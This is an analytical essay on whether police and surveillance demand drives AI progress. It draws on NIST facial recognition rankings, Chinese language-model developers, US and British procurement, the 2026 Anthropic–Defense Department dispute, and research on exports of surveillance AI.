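Beraja and colleagues suggest that China's autocratic politics may be stimulating innovation in AI, but every firm in their data works on facial recognition. They note that computer vision made up 31.7% of the AI papers posted to a leading preprint site in 2020. Facial recognition is only one part of computer vision, which also includes reading medical scans and steering cars.

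Suppose police contracts lead a firm to hire 100 engineers. AI gains people if most of them would otherwise have written shopping apps, but if most would have worked on language models at Baidu, they have only moved from language research to facial recognition. The firm could register the same number of new products in either case, so that number alone can't show whether AI as a whole gained people.

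Accuracy tests can show whether Chinese firms led in facial recognition. The best evidence on whether demand for it sped up AI as a whole is where the people, money and computers behind later models came from.

### Did Chinese firms stay ahead in facial recognition?

Beraja and colleagues argue that police contracts pushed the firms that won them to the technological frontier. In the 2020 ranking they cite from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Chinese firms held the top four places, and firms from outside China and Russia held five of the next six.

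NIST lets developers from any country submit algorithms for free, and tests them on photos that the developers never see. In its verification test, the software checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. In the identification test, it searches for one face among millions, as police do with a photo of a suspect.

Chinese firms stayed near the top for several years. Beijing's Deep Glint led the verification ranking in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. In February 2023, CloudWalk and SenseTime each led several identification categories, but France's Idemia led a mugshot category with 99.88% accuracy and Japan's NEC led another, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

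A year later, Megvii was tied for first place in verification, according to ID Tech's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report* (2024). By October 2024, a start-up from Kazakhstan had the best results in four verification categories. CloudWalk, Megvii and SenseTime were still among the leaders, according to Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics image quality testing*.

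The leaders have changed more since then. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* named six developers that were still among the most accurate in verification, including CloudWalk but not SenseTime, Megvii or Yitu. The American firm ROC came fourth in matching mugshots. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said it came first in most identification categories, including a search of 12 million identities.

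A little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, then rose quickly up the identification ranking, according to Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026). The leaders in verification also changed that month, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026).

This does not prove that SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu got worse. Taking part is voluntary, and they may have stopped submitting new algorithms when they turned to other products. But Chinese firms no longer dominate the top of the field as they did in 2020.

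Coming first also means less than it used to, because the gaps between developers were narrowing by August 2026, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*. Even ordinary algorithms have become good. In the March results, Iris ID ranked 112th in matching border photos but missed only about one true match in 93 when set to allow one false match per million comparisons.

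### Did the progress depend on police data?

Much of the progress came from firms with no access to Chinese police video. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) compared old and new algorithms on two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. With a 2014 algorithm, 48% of pairs of different people would have received a similarity score at least as high as the Lennon pair's. With a 2025 algorithm from the American firm Paravision, fewer than one in two million would have.

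Grother uses DeepFace, a 2014 system, to illustrate the arrival of deep neural networks. Facebook built it and trained it on photos from its own social network, so an important early advance came from a company with a great deal of private data.

Most of the leading Western firms still sell to governments. IDEMIA Public Security serves 600 government bodies, and ROC (2025) advertises its software for border checks and large investigative searches. NEC, which did well in the tests covered by ID Tech's *NEC Face Recognition Tech Outperforms in Latest NIST Accuracy Tests* (2025), depends much less on the police because it earns most of its money from computer systems and telecoms equipment. State demand may therefore matter for facial recognition everywhere, but a firm can become a leader without supplying software for an autocracy's street cameras.

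If the amount of police video decided which firms lead, a start-up from Kazakhstan, a country of only about 20 million people, should have found Chinese firms very hard to beat. So its success doesn't clearly support the loop, even though Kazakhstan is also an autocracy.

The rankings are a weaker guide to street surveillance, because mugshots and border photos are usually much clearer than street video. Grother also used difficult photos of himself to search for his face among 12 million people. Only one algorithm, a Chinese one, found him from one of these photos, and it listed him as its 15th most likely match. A single photo is weak evidence, but Chinese firms may have an advantage on the hardest images. NIST's separate test of faces in video would be a better way to check.

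### What the facial recognition firms did after 2022

SenseTime made the biggest move into general AI. It opened a large computing centre in Shanghai in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and launched its SenseNova models in April 2023. It also helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, develop a language model called InternLM. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, directed the laboratory at the time.

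The other three firms did less. CloudWalk launched a language model called Congrong in May 2023. Megvii gave up its plan to list in Shanghai in 2024, and its co-founder Yin Qi moved into driving software. Yitu designed its own AI chip in 2019 but has not produced a widely used language model.

All of these language models came after ChatGPT. The firms already had money, researchers and computers before then, so their experience with facial recognition did not lead them to the next breakthrough. But most American technology companies were also slow to anticipate it, even though they had no comparable police business to distract them.

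### Who built China's leading language models?

Other companies built the strongest Chinese language models, although several of them hired people from facial recognition firms.

| Developer | Origin | Main early funding | Link to facial recognition firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund High-Flyer | The hedge fund's profits | None known |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Online shopping and cloud company | Its own revenue | Owned shares in SenseTime |
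| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Start-up founded in 2023 | Venture capital and Alibaba | A co-founder worked at Megvii |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Tsinghua University laboratory | Venture capital and state funds | None known |
| MiniMax | Start-up founded around the end of 2021 | Venture capital and technology companies | Its founder was a SenseTime executive |
| StepFun | Start-up led by a former Microsoft executive | Venture capital and state funds | Its chief scientist worked at Megvii |

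Alibaba and High-Flyer did not need police contracts to pay for language models. Alibaba has sold systems for managing cities, but that business is tiny compared with its online shops. High-Flyer made its money by using computers to trade shares.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, using 2,048 Nvidia chips for about eight weeks, according to its December 2024 technical report. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 a combined score of 94.1 on four tests, almost the same as the 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

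Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones since then. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models from any country have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Readers discussing *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, matched DeepSeek's V4-Pro with American models released five months earlier or eight to nine months earlier, depending on the tests.

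The companies releasing open-weight models are varied enough that they are unlikely to have all depended on one kind of customer. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a review of new models, covers releases from MiniMax, Alibaba and the payments company Ant Group in a single week in February.

### What carried over from facial recognition

The best evidence that work on facial recognition carried over to AI in general is the people who moved between them. Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax, had been a vice president of SenseTime and the chief technology officer of its Smart City business. He had therefore run technical work for the customers that matter to the loop, and he then used his experience to build language models. At least one of his co-founders also came from SenseTime.

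Megvii's researchers moved to a wider range of companies. Zhou Xinyu left to co-found Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. Zhang Xiangyu became chief scientist of StepFun, and Yin Qi became its chairman in January 2026.

Zhang's career also shows why it is hard to give police demand the credit. In 2015 he and three colleagues at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing invented residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a neural network and make very deep networks easier to train. Almost all language models now use them. This was probably the most valuable idea to pass from vision to language, and Zhang helped develop it before he joined Megvii.

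Police demand increased the supply of skilled people only if it drew them into AI or led to better training than they would have had elsewhere. Yan already had a doctorate in computer vision when he joined SenseTime. Without the police market, he might have gone to Baidu or to a university. But SenseTime gave him experience running large engineering teams and training models on many chips at once, which few Chinese employers could offer in 2018.

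Computers were more directly useful for other kinds of AI. SenseTime could use its Shanghai centre to train language models and rent out the remaining capacity. But city customers had provided little of SenseTime's cash, so investors probably paid for most of the centre.

Facial recognition firms could have encouraged or discouraged investment in later AI start-ups. Their early success showed that Chinese AI start-ups could attract billions of dollars. By 2022, they had become a warning to investors, because SenseTime was losing money and Yitu had failed to list. Investors who backed MiniMax and Moonshot may have been encouraged by the early success or may simply have ignored the later problems.

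### Why police data helps so little, and what the work may have cost

Street video contains almost no text, so it is little use for training language models. Some newer models also learn from images and video, but training them requires varied material with good descriptions. A street camera records the same scene all day, and its footage has no captions.

Police forces also have text, such as case files and witness statements. If a developer got access to 10 million case files of 5,000 tokens each, they would add up to 50 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The files might be useful for a legal assistant, but they would hardly change a general model.

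In facial recognition, a firm can use police data for both government and commercial products, as the economists' theory describes. Language models differ greatly from this case because their most useful data comes from websites, books and computer code, most of which a developer can obtain without a police contract.

Police demand for facial recognition may also have held back language research in China. The country's facial recognition boom came just as American laboratories were developing the methods behind ChatGPT. If the boom kept many of China's best researchers working on facial recognition, it delayed their work on language by several years.

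Nobody has measured how much talent police suppliers drew away from other AI work. A useful study would follow Chinese AI graduates from the same universities and years, and compare those who joined police suppliers with similar graduates who did not. It would need to count both those who moved from other kinds of AI and those who would otherwise have left the field. The few famous careers described above can't show how large the effect was, because people who moved successfully are much easier to find than people who stayed.

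### Do security agencies now buy language models?

Chinese security agencies have started to use language models, but mostly by adapting existing ones. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), a report by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, examined procurement documents and found that police bodies as well as the armed forces were seeking systems built on DeepSeek's models.

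DeepSeek lets anyone download these models for free. If a police force pays RMB3 million for a system that summarises case files, it might spend RMB2 million on servers and RMB1 million on a contractor to install and adapt the model. DeepSeek would receive none of that money, and any prestige it gained would not fund much research.

Censorship is another use of AI. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 texts, including complaints about corrupt police officers and rural poverty. It also contained instructions for a language model to pick out politically sensitive material. The instructions described this as "public opinion work", a term that usually refers to censorship and propaganda. It is not clear who built the system.

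OpenAI has found similar interest among its own users. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The tool seemed to rely at least partly on Llama, a free model from the American company Meta.

OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI did not find that anyone had built it. Such reports show what some officials want, but they cover only users OpenAI caught, so they can't show how common or expensive these projects are.

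### Do these purchases pay for better models?

Some developers earn money from government customers. Zhipu installs models on customers' own computers, which suits agencies that want to keep their data private. But its total revenue in 2024 was only about a seventh of its research spending, so investors would have had to pay for most of the research even if every customer had been a police force.

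Police forces therefore benefit from better language models without paying for much of their development. Progress in AI may help the government keep control, even though its demand for control doesn't drive that progress. Police could keep getting better tools even if they bought very little, as long as developers kept releasing their models for free.

Censorship rules also create demand for AI from private companies, which have to follow them. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes in *The Party's AI* (2025) how large Chinese technology companies develop AI to censor their own platforms and also sell such tools to other businesses. A count of police contracts would miss this market. The demand may pay for better filters, but recognising forbidden topics is a much narrower task than writing software or doing research.

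The institute also found that the Chinese government supports language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor what people say in them. State demand is most likely to lead to something new here, because these languages have few commercial customers and little text on the open web. A model that reads Tibetan well would give the police a new ability but add little to general AI capabilities.

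## Does surveillance demand work the same way in democracies?

American security agencies helped create facial recognition, mostly by paying for research and public tests rather than finished systems. US immigration officers and British police now mostly buy existing products, which probably advances the technology less. Courts, legislatures and suppliers can also obstruct purchases, but so far they have more often changed which companies sell which products than stopped agencies from getting them.

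### From secret research to public tests

Woodrow Bledsoe, a mathematician in Palo Alto, California, built one of the first facial recognition systems with two colleagues in 1964 and 1965. An intelligence agency that he did not name in print funded the project. An operator marked points such as the pupils and the corners of the mouth on about 40 photos an hour, and a computer compared 20 distances calculated from those points. The agency let Bledsoe publish very little, and the project led to no known product.

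The Defense Department worked much more openly when it began FERET, its Face Recognition Technology programme, in 1993. Its counterdrug office spent about $6.5 million over several years. University laboratories used the money to develop algorithms, and the programme collected 14,126 photos of 1,199 people. Government scientists then tested the algorithms on photos the developers had not seen.

Research from FERET reached the market through two companies. Scientists from Rockefeller University founded Visionics, and Viisage licensed a method from MIT. Both companies sold facial recognition to government agencies and other customers, and both later became part of L-1 Identity Solutions. Most of L-1 ended up in Idemia, a French company that still leads some accuracy tests.

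FERET's tests were forerunners of today's NIST tests, which the US government pays for and any developer can enter. Chinese firms have used the NIST tests to measure their progress. By contrast, only the firm that wins a Chinese police contract gets access to whatever data comes with it.

US intelligence agencies later funded face recognition research through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Its Janus programme, which began in 2014, paid for work on recognising faces in bad light, at odd angles and in video. The first public test set from Janus covered 500 people. Brendan Klare, lead author on the paper that introduced it, co-founded ROC, now one of the leading American developers of face recognition. But Janus did not start the shift to deep neural networks, since Facebook published DeepFace, which used one, in the year Janus began.

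Another IARPA programme, Babel, paid for recordings of telephone speech in about 25 languages, including Pashto and Zulu, and for software to search them for a spoken word. Some of this work went into Kaldi, a free toolkit that many companies used to build speech recognition. Like China's support for models in Tibetan and Uyghur, Babel funded work that few private customers wanted.

The CIA also supports young companies through In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor set up in 1999. In-Q-Tel typically buys a small stake and pays the company to adapt its product for intelligence agencies. In the mid-2000s it put about $2 million into Palantir, whose software joins records from separate databases so users can search them together. By 2024, commercial customers provided about 45% of Palantir's $2.9 billion revenue. In-Q-Tel also backed Keyhole, a mapping company that Google bought and turned into Google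 Earth. These are the most famous successes among In-Q-Tel's hundreds of investments, so they don't show what a typical one achieves.

### Does defence spending lead companies to do more research?

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) estimated the usual effect of government research money in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* by comparing industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and firms within France. A simple comparison will exaggerate the benefit if governments favour industries that are already growing, so they used predicted defence research spending as an instrument. The prediction depends on a country's total defence research budget, which usually follows wars and politics more than the prospects of any one industry.

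"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. In an industry where the government pays for $200 million of research and companies pay for $400 million, an extra $20 million from the government would lead companies to spend $20 million to $24 million more. The extra private research also raised productivity.

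Some of the benefit went abroad, where private research in the same industry also rose. A government that funds facial recognition to get ahead of its rivals may therefore help them too.

The result covers research funding across many industries. It is much weaker evidence about a police force that buys a licence for existing software, because that purchase may involve no research.

### Open and specific contracts

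The wording of a contract can matter more than its size. The US Air Force awards small research contracts to small firms through competitions, which used to be for very specific products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two types of competition.

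Their method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. For example, a school might give a scholarship to every pupil who scores at least 70 in an exam. Pupils who score 69 and 71 are about equally able, so if those with 71 do much better afterwards, the scholarship is probably the reason. In the Air Force competitions, several officials score each proposal independently and the budget determines how many firms win, so no single official can easily push a favourite above the cut-off.

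The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards before. The table shows the effect of winning, with figures in percentage points where the estimate is clear enough to be useful.

| Later outcome | Open award | Specific award |
|---|---|---|
| Regular defence contract | +11.4 | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 | No significant effect |
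| Any patent | +8.9 | Negative, weakly significant |
| Highly original patent | +7 | No significant effect |
| Another small research award | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

The open awards' better results did not come from more money, since they were worth about $50,000 each and the specific awards about $150,000. Winning a specific award seems mainly to have helped firms win more awards of the same kind.

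Open competitions also attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, which might have done better under any contract. But Howell and colleagues found similar results for 507 firms that had applied to a specific competition before trying an open one. Winning an open award raised these firms' chance of a regular defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Even among specific competitions, winners did better on patents when the topic was looser.

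The likely explanation is that an open award lets a firm adapt something it is already building for private customers, then show investors that the Air Force, a very large customer, is interested. Anduril, a defence start-up that also makes surveillance towers for the US border, won an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million of military contracts by the end of 2023.

### Why did specific police contracts seem to help in China?

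Most police contracts look more like the Air Force's specific awards. The police force in Heilongjiang, for example, ordered a system for 30 million faces rather than inviting firms to propose their own ideas. Going by the Air Force results, such contracts should do little for commercial innovation, yet Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms released more commercial software after winning them.

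Access to data could explain the difference, since a firm that wins an Air Force research award doesn't get police video. Facial recognition is also easier to resell than most military technology. A firm can adapt a face-matching algorithm for an office building, but a new aircraft coating may have only a few possible buyers.

The studies also differ in ways that make the Chinese result look stronger. A firm can register a software product much more easily than it can obtain a patent or persuade investors to back it. The Chinese studies also compare firms that won different contracts at different times, which is less convincing than the Air Force comparison of firms that only just won with firms that only just lost. Chinese agencies often score competing bids too, so an economist who obtained the scores could make the same comparison for police contracts. That would be the best available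 test of whether those contracts make firms more innovative.

### What American and British agencies buy now

In July 2025 Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, about $75 billion to spend over roughly four years. ICE's normal budget had been about $10 billion a year. About $45 billion of the new money is for detention, and the rest is for officers, deportation flights, technology and other enforcement.

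Surveillance software is cheap by comparison. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps officers choose whom to arrest and tracks who has left the country. In September it signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview AI, whose software searches for a face among tens of billions of photos the company copied from the web. ICE said it would use Clearview to investigate child sexual abuse and assaults on officers. Together the two contracts are worth less than 0.05% of the new money, although ICE has many other technology contracts.

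ICE officers also carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photo files. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, names the Japanese company NEC as the supplier.

NEC also supplies London's Metropolitan Police with live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the force scanned more than 3 million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. In January 2026 the British government said it would increase the number of facial recognition vans available to police in England and Wales from 10 to 50.

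### Do these purchases advance the technology?

These purchases mostly apply existing technology. NEC's technology was already among the most accurate, and a few dozen vans are unlikely to change the company's research plans.

In the Chinese studies, state demand speeds up AI mainly by giving companies access to data, and that effect looks weak in democracies. The Metropolitan Police says it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match the watchlist, which leaves almost nothing for NEC to train on. Clearview's data flows in the opposite direction, since the company collected its photos from websites and sells the police access to them. US agencies keep photos from Mobile Fortify for years, but no public document shows that NEC can reuse them.

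Palantir is a better candidate, because ICE is paying it to build something new. But the whole contract is worth only about 1% of Palantir's 2024 revenue. ICE awarded it without competition as an addition to a system Palantir has supplied since 2014, arguing that another firm would take too long. This resembles the Air Force's specific awards, which mainly helped the winner get more work of the same kind.

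Clearview might not survive without sales to the police, so government demand can keep a specialised firm in business even if it does little for AI as a whole. The purchases also make agencies more capable whether or not they lead to better software, since even an algorithm that is several years old can let an officer use a phone to identify a stranger.

### What bans and court rulings have stopped

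In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. These bans do not bind federal agencies such as ICE, and some have not lasted. New Orleans restricted the technology in 2020 and loosened its rules in 2022. *The Washington Post* found in 2025 that the city's police had received live alerts from a private camera network, which even the looser rules did not allow.

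In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force wrote clearer rules and resumed using the technology. The ruling probably made the practice fairer, but other forces could also learn from it how to use the technology legally.

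A lawsuit in Illinois, which bars companies from collecting people's faceprints without consent, changed Clearview's business more. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, but it could still sell to police outside Illinois. The settlement therefore cut the link from police work to commercial products but barely affected Clearview's sales to the state, which made the company more dependent on government customers.

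The European Union's AI Act goes further, and since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places. There are exceptions for finding victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one. The Act also bans companies from building facial recognition databases by copying photos indiscriminately from the web, which is how Clearview built its database.

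The Act is more lenient about searches of recorded footage than of live video, and it does not cover national security at all. Stricter rules for live video give protesters limited protection, because a government that wants to punish them can identify them afterwards from recordings, as Belarus did.

These limits still make democracies different. A Chinese company or resident cannot realistically get a court to stop the police from using facial recognition. But none of the American or British limits ended police demand for it, and political support for a ban can disappear after a rise in crime.

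### When suppliers refuse

Companies can also refuse to sell. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until Congress passed a law. Police could still buy from NEC, Idemia, Clearview and others. A refusal matters much more when few other companies can supply a comparable product.

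In 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these contractual limits or see how the Department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

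In autumn 2025 the Department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

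Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

### The arguments on each side

Both sides accepted that the Department must obey the law. They disagreed about whether the law is a sufficient limit on surveillance.

Anthropic argued that existing laws are not enough, because Congress wrote them before AI made mass surveillance easy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A human analyst could use such records to piece together the lives of a few people, but an AI model could do it for millions. Anthropic also told the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The company said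 it respected the military's right to make its own decisions and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

The Department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a contractor should not have a veto. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that "military authority and operational control" do not belong to a technology company, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. A Pentagon spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which the Department worried could be dangerous during an operation.

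Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance of Americans matters only where that surveillance is legal, or where government lawyers might decide it is. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want the restriction, but the Department also has good reason to object, since the company would be forbidding something that Congress had not.

The Department also argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael warned in a four-page memo that a hostile company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that the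 two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

### What the refusal changed

After the refusal, the Department could still get AI from another company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The government also remained interested in Anthropic. In April the company discussed its new model, Mythos, with the White House, and the court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications, had begun to use it.

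Anthropic could have lost much more than a $200 million agreement. It presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Many of its private customers also work for the military, so the government could put pressure on Anthropic through them. A company that earns most of its money from private customers can therefore still depend on the state in ways its accounts don't show.

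Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic at all, but the government later described the ban more narrowly. Its lawyers said in court that the contractors could still use Claude for their non-military work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing.

### Where the case stands

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. The court added that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*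 (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Department in the case about the second law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that relying on Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she called the Department's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no sign of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

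The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain for now, even though the California court rejected the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

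## Does exporting surveillance AI strengthen governments abroad?

Surveillance technology from abroad has probably helped autocracies monitor and censor their citizens, but there is little evidence that it has kept them in power. China has more recorded export deals in surveillance AI than any other country, and its sales, unlike American sales, lean towards autocracies. But more than four fifths of the recorded deals involve suppliers from countries other than China.

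### Why demand at home can lead to exports

The home-market effect is the tendency of countries to export the products that their own customers buy in unusually large amounts. It arises when a product is expensive to develop but cheap to reproduce. If a surveillance system costs $50 million to develop and $1 million to install in each city, a firm that sells to 100 cities at home breaks even at $1.5 million per city, while a firm that sells to ten needs $6 million. The first firm can therefore undercut the second abroad.

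The effect also requires that it be harder to sell abroad than at home. Otherwise the second firm could sell to the same 100 cities and spread its costs just as widely. Police forces often prefer domestic suppliers, so surveillance technology probably meets this condition.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (last revised April 2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues argue that the Chinese government's demand for surveillance has increased exports in this way. They had earlier found that firms were more likely to export after getting police contracts, which fits the argument. But Chinese AI firms also receive subsidies, and state banks lend foreign governments money to buy Chinese systems, so exports might have grown without much police demand at home.

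Arnaud Costinot and colleagues found a way around this problem for medicines in 2019. They predicted each country's burden of disease from the age and sex of its population, which drug companies cannot influence, and found that countries export more of the drugs their own people need. The surveillance study has no comparable way to predict demand, so it can show that China exports a lot of surveillance AI, but not how much of this is due to police demand.

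### Who sells to whom?

In 2019, the political scientist Steven Feldstein wrote the first broad survey of the market, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, for the Carnegie Endowment. He found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Advanced democracies were more likely to use the technology than closed autocracies (51% versus 37%).

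Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, so he could offer only a snapshot. Beraja and colleagues confirmed 313 deals from his 1,300 sources, then searched the news and the websites of surveillance AI companies for more. They found 1,636 deals in total between 2008 and 2021, of which China had 250 and the United States 215.

The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies. The economists group autocracies with weak democracies, using a standard rating of political institutions.

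| Supplier | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals as weak democracies and autocracies, partly because they are richer. China supplied about a quarter of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies, compared with 9% in mature democracies. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the averages behind them imply about 190 Chinese deals, while the study's text gives 238 for the same 100 countries.

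### How large is China's advantage?

China exports a lot of almost everything, so a large number of surveillance deals could simply reflect its size. Beraja and colleagues therefore compare surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics:

trade_ijs = β0 + β1 China_i + β2 AI_s + β3 (China_i × AI_s) + X_ij + u_ijs

The outcome trade_ijs is 1 if country i exports technology s to country j, and 0 otherwise. China_i is 1 if the exporter is China, and AI_s is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. X_ij contains characteristics of the two countries, such as the sizes of their economies and the distance between them, and u_ijs is the remaining variation. β3 measures how much larger China's export advantage is in surveillance AI than in other advanced technologies.

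China's estimated advantage over similar economies in exporting surveillance AI, relative to robots, is 47 percentage points. For example, China might sell robots to 95 of 100 countries and surveillance AI to 80, a drop of 15 points, while a similar economy sells robots to 95 and surveillance AI to 33, a drop of 62 points. The advantage is the 47-point difference between the two drops, so China can have it even while selling surveillance AI to fewer countries than robots.

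The comparison is with the rest of the world, including more than 100 exporters, most of which sold no surveillance AI. China's lead over the United States alone is much smaller, at 17 points (standard error 4), but the evidence for it is still clear.

The data could also exaggerate the lead. Customs officials record trade in lasers, but there is no customs code for AI, so a facial recognition sale enters the data only if a company or a journalist publicises it. If Chinese firms publicise more of their foreign deals than other firms do, they will seem to export more. Excluding American firms, which might hide sales to autocracies, gives similar results, but this check doesn't cover secretive firms in other countries.

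A count of deals also doesn't measure how much money changed hands, and the economists know the value of only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest, so there is no sign that Chinese deals were unusually small or large.

### Does China favour autocracies?

China's surveillance AI deals are split almost equally between mature democracies and a second group, made up of autocracies and weak democracies. The economists find a tilt towards the second group when they compare these deals with China's other advanced exports, which go to both groups at similar rates. Relative to those exports, autocracies and weak democracies are 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points.

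For American exports the tilt is close to zero (−1.5 points, standard error 7.7). Three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, have announced bans on certain sales, the first of them in 2018. These bans did not create the difference between the two countries, because American sales leaned even more towards democracies before then.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, found no such tilt toward autocracies in projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that sells many of these systems. The study examined 153 Huawei projects in a database of Chinese development finance from 2000 to 2017. Poorer countries, more populous countries and countries that already received Chinese aid got more from Huawei, but autocracies did not once the study accounted for these factors. Most of the money went to communications projects, so the two studies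 may both be right if autocracies have a special interest in surveillance but not in phone networks.

### Do governments buy after unrest?

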